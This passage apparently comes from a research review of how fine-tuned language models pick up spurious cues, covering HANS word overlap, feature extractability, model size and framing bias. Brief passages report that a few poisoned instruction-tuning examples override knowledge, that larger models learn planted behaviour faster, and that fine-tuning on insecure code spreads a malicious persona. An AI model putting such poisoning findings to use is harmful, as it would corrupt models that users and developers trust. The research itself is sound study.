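Rajaee and colleagues question whether counterexamples to the word-overlap correlation matter as much as Tu and colleagues concluded. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, then trained it further on about 66,000 MNLI examples that a much simpler model had never learnt or had learnt and forgotten. Accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS rose from 29.3% to 55.9%. The gain was similar when they left out the clearest counterexamples, which have full overlap but no entailment.

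However, BERT had already been trained on those counterexamples in the first round, which used all of MNLI. Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the only round of fine-tuning, so their experiment is a better test of whether a model needs them at all.

A small number of fine-tuning examples can also override what a model learnt in pre-training. According to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 examples linking an obviously negative phrase with positive labels could override a model's existing knowledge of the phrase.

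### Predicting which feature a model will use

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a model uses a spurious feature or the intended one depends on how easily it can extract each feature after pre-training and on how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contain.

They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone a list that states which sentences have a feature, when the recipient already has the sentences and the pre-trained model. The better a classifier can predict the list, the fewer bits the sender needs. To calculate the MDL, Lovering and colleagues train a classifier on successively larger blocks of examples and add up the cost of encoding each new block. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. They then compare the cue with the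 core feature:

relative extractability = MDL(cue) / MDL(core feature)

A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract than the cue. If the cue takes 100 bits and the core feature takes 400, the ratio is 0.25, and the model should need many counterexamples before it stops using the cue.

They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network without pre-training. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

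They then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, starting with 2,000 examples for each of 20 combinations of cue and core feature. In one combination, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. For each combination, they recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect on the test.

Models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Some models used the core feature without any counterexamples when it was easy enough to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

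Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not prove that extractability causes the choice. Hall and colleagues came closer to a causal test by blending two photographs, one that determined the label and one that carried the cue. When the cue was faint, it was less strongly correlated with the network's predictions than with the labels in the training data. As the cue became more visible than the other photograph, the network began to amplify the correlation, and the amplification grew.

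When amplification occurred also depended on how easily the network could extract each feature. In the experiments with inverted images, amplification was strongest early in training, before the network had learnt to recognise the classes. When Hall and colleagues instead made inversion the label and the object's class the cue, early training weakened the link between cue and label.

This fits the earlier cases, in which models picked up names, dates and shared words more easily than sarcasm or the structure of an argument. It may also explain why extra pre-training helps with some cues and not others, since more pre-training can make both the cue and the core feature easier to extract.

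### Larger models

Researchers can make a model larger without improving the features it starts with. In their Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues passed every photograph through the same fixed, pre-trained network and varied only the size of the classifier trained on its output. Pham and colleagues compared pre-trained networks of different sizes on the same dataset and found that a 152-layer network had about 18% less error in its worst group than an 18-layer one. For networks without pre-training, increasing the size did not hurt, but it did not help consistently.

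A larger classifier on the same features mainly has more capacity to memorise exceptions, while a larger pre-trained network may also make the core feature easier to extract. This difference, along with the difference in reweighting described earlier, may explain why the two groups disagree about the effect of model size.

Hall and colleagues found that amplification in rates was lowest at an intermediate capacity. They suggest that a network with too little capacity relies on the easy cue, while one with a lot of capacity can use the cue as well as the core feature to become more confident. The weight decay that minimised amplification was almost three times the value that gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone would not have minimised amplification. The rank of a LoRA update, which also limits capacity, had effects in both directions too.

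Larger pre-trained language models usually did better on word overlap in Tu and colleagues' experiments and when Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on 16 examples. But greater size did not help in the experiments on invented people in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. Larger models can also learn unwanted links faster. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that they learned deliberately planted behaviour faster on average, although the Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite trend.

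Hindsight Neglect, a task from a public contest, suggests why greater ability can first hurt and then help. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the task, in which a model must say whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model could judge by the odds or just by the result.

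In the final question, judging a bet by its odds gives a different answer from judging it by its result. For example, a man has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and he wins. The bet was a mistake, but a model that judges by the result will call it right. Small models guessed at random. Many larger ones scored below chance, which suggests that they had picked up the accidental pattern. In Google's PaLM series, the largest models recovered, and GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

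McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can infer the intended task despite misleading examples in the prompt. Their test does not change the model's weights, so it shows only that larger models may notice an accidental pattern that smaller ones miss. It does not show what larger models would learn if fine-tuned on the same examples.

Spurious correlations also affect newer models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and do worse when a familiar pattern appears in another area. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because the researchers could not confirm that these models were trained on the dataset containing the links. The study did not include models that reason step by step.

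Any comparison of model sizes also needs several runs of each model, because a difference between one small model and one large model could easily be due to the random seed. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 runs of BERT that had similar accuracy on MNLI, but ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS non-entailments that rearrange or select words from the premise.

### Does a smaller model acquire a framing bias sooner?

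In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used LoRA to train models to judge whether claims were true. Each claim appeared in its original wording and in up to five other styles, such as an appeal to experts or to general agreement. They report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became biased after 2,000 examples, while an 8-billion-parameter one took about 15,000.

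They based this comparison on whether a model rejected fewer than half of the false claims and whether, on average, it gave false claims a more than 50% probability of being true. The table shows the rejection rate and the average probability as percentages.

| Model | Training examples | False claims rejected | Average probability given to false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0 | 55.6 | 44.0 |
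| 3 billion | 2,000 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| 8 billion | 1,000 | 44.9 | 53.7 |
| 8 billion | 10,000 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| 8 billion | 15,000 | 44.9 | 51.5 |

The larger model was past both thresholds before any fine-tuning. It moved back across them at 10,000 examples and crossed them again at 15,000. The figures therefore do not show that it resisted the bias for longer.

The measurements by De Lima and colleagues also capture a general tendency to accept false claims, which may have nothing to do with style. To create a framing bias, they reduced the penalty for accepting false claims in one chosen style. When they did this for appeals to experts, the probability that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to false claims rose by 4.7 to 5.6 percentage points in all six wordings. The increase was no larger for appeals to experts than for the original wording.

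The effect also depended on the type of model. With ordinary training on 200,000 examples, the average probability given to false claims rose to 75.0% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 78.5% to 1.1% in Mistral 7B, a model of similar size.

### The eight cases compared

The table below lists the kind of amplification that the evidence supports in each case. "None shown" means that a model relied on the cue, or may have, but the experiments did not establish any of the three kinds.

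The entry for word overlap is inferred from two studies. By McCoy and colleagues' count, about 89% of the MNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs with full overlap. It predicted "entailment" for 99.7% of the entailments and 86.7% of the non-entailments. If BERT had the same error rates on full-overlap pairs like those in MNLI, it would predict "entailment" for about 98% of them, 9 points more than the true share. The bias was much weaker when even a few words differed, and when the sentences shared few or no words, BERT was biased towards "non-entailment".

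Adding counterexamples is one of the better-supported remedies, and it can help with patterns beyond those added. Adding McCoy and colleagues' HANS-like examples also improved BERT's results on comparisons such as "more cheerful than", which the examples did not contain. The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones.

| Case | Training examples | Cue | Model | Amplification | What reduced the problem |
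|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument test (ARCT) | 1,210 | "Not" and other words in the warrants | BERT | Stronger reliance | Training on mirrored arguments, at least in part |
| Cause-and-effect test (COPA) | 500 | Common words in the answers | BERT | None shown | Training on mirrored examples |
| Fake news | About 200 to 8,600 | Names of people | BERT | None shown | Replacing names with roles, slightly |
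| Biographies | Hundreds of thousands | Pronouns and other signs of gender | Simple classifiers and RoBERTa | Close to amplification in rates | Removing names and pronouns, in part |
| Word overlap | 48 to 393,000 | Words shared by two sentences | BERT and RoBERTa | In rates, by inference | Counterexamples, more pre-training, or keeping weights near their pre-trained values |
| Overparameterised models | 3,000 in the simulation | A simulated feature, or the background or gender in photographs | Linear classifiers and image networks | Stronger reliance in larger models trained with reweighting | Discarding examples until the groups were equal |
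| A word tied to a label | 25,000 film reviews | A planted date | Language models fine-tuned with LoRA | None shown, as the date already predicted the label perfectly | Paraphrasing the training texts, in part |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | No cue in the input, but a malicious persona in every answer | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Spread | Blocking the strongest direction of the update, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did with Qwen |
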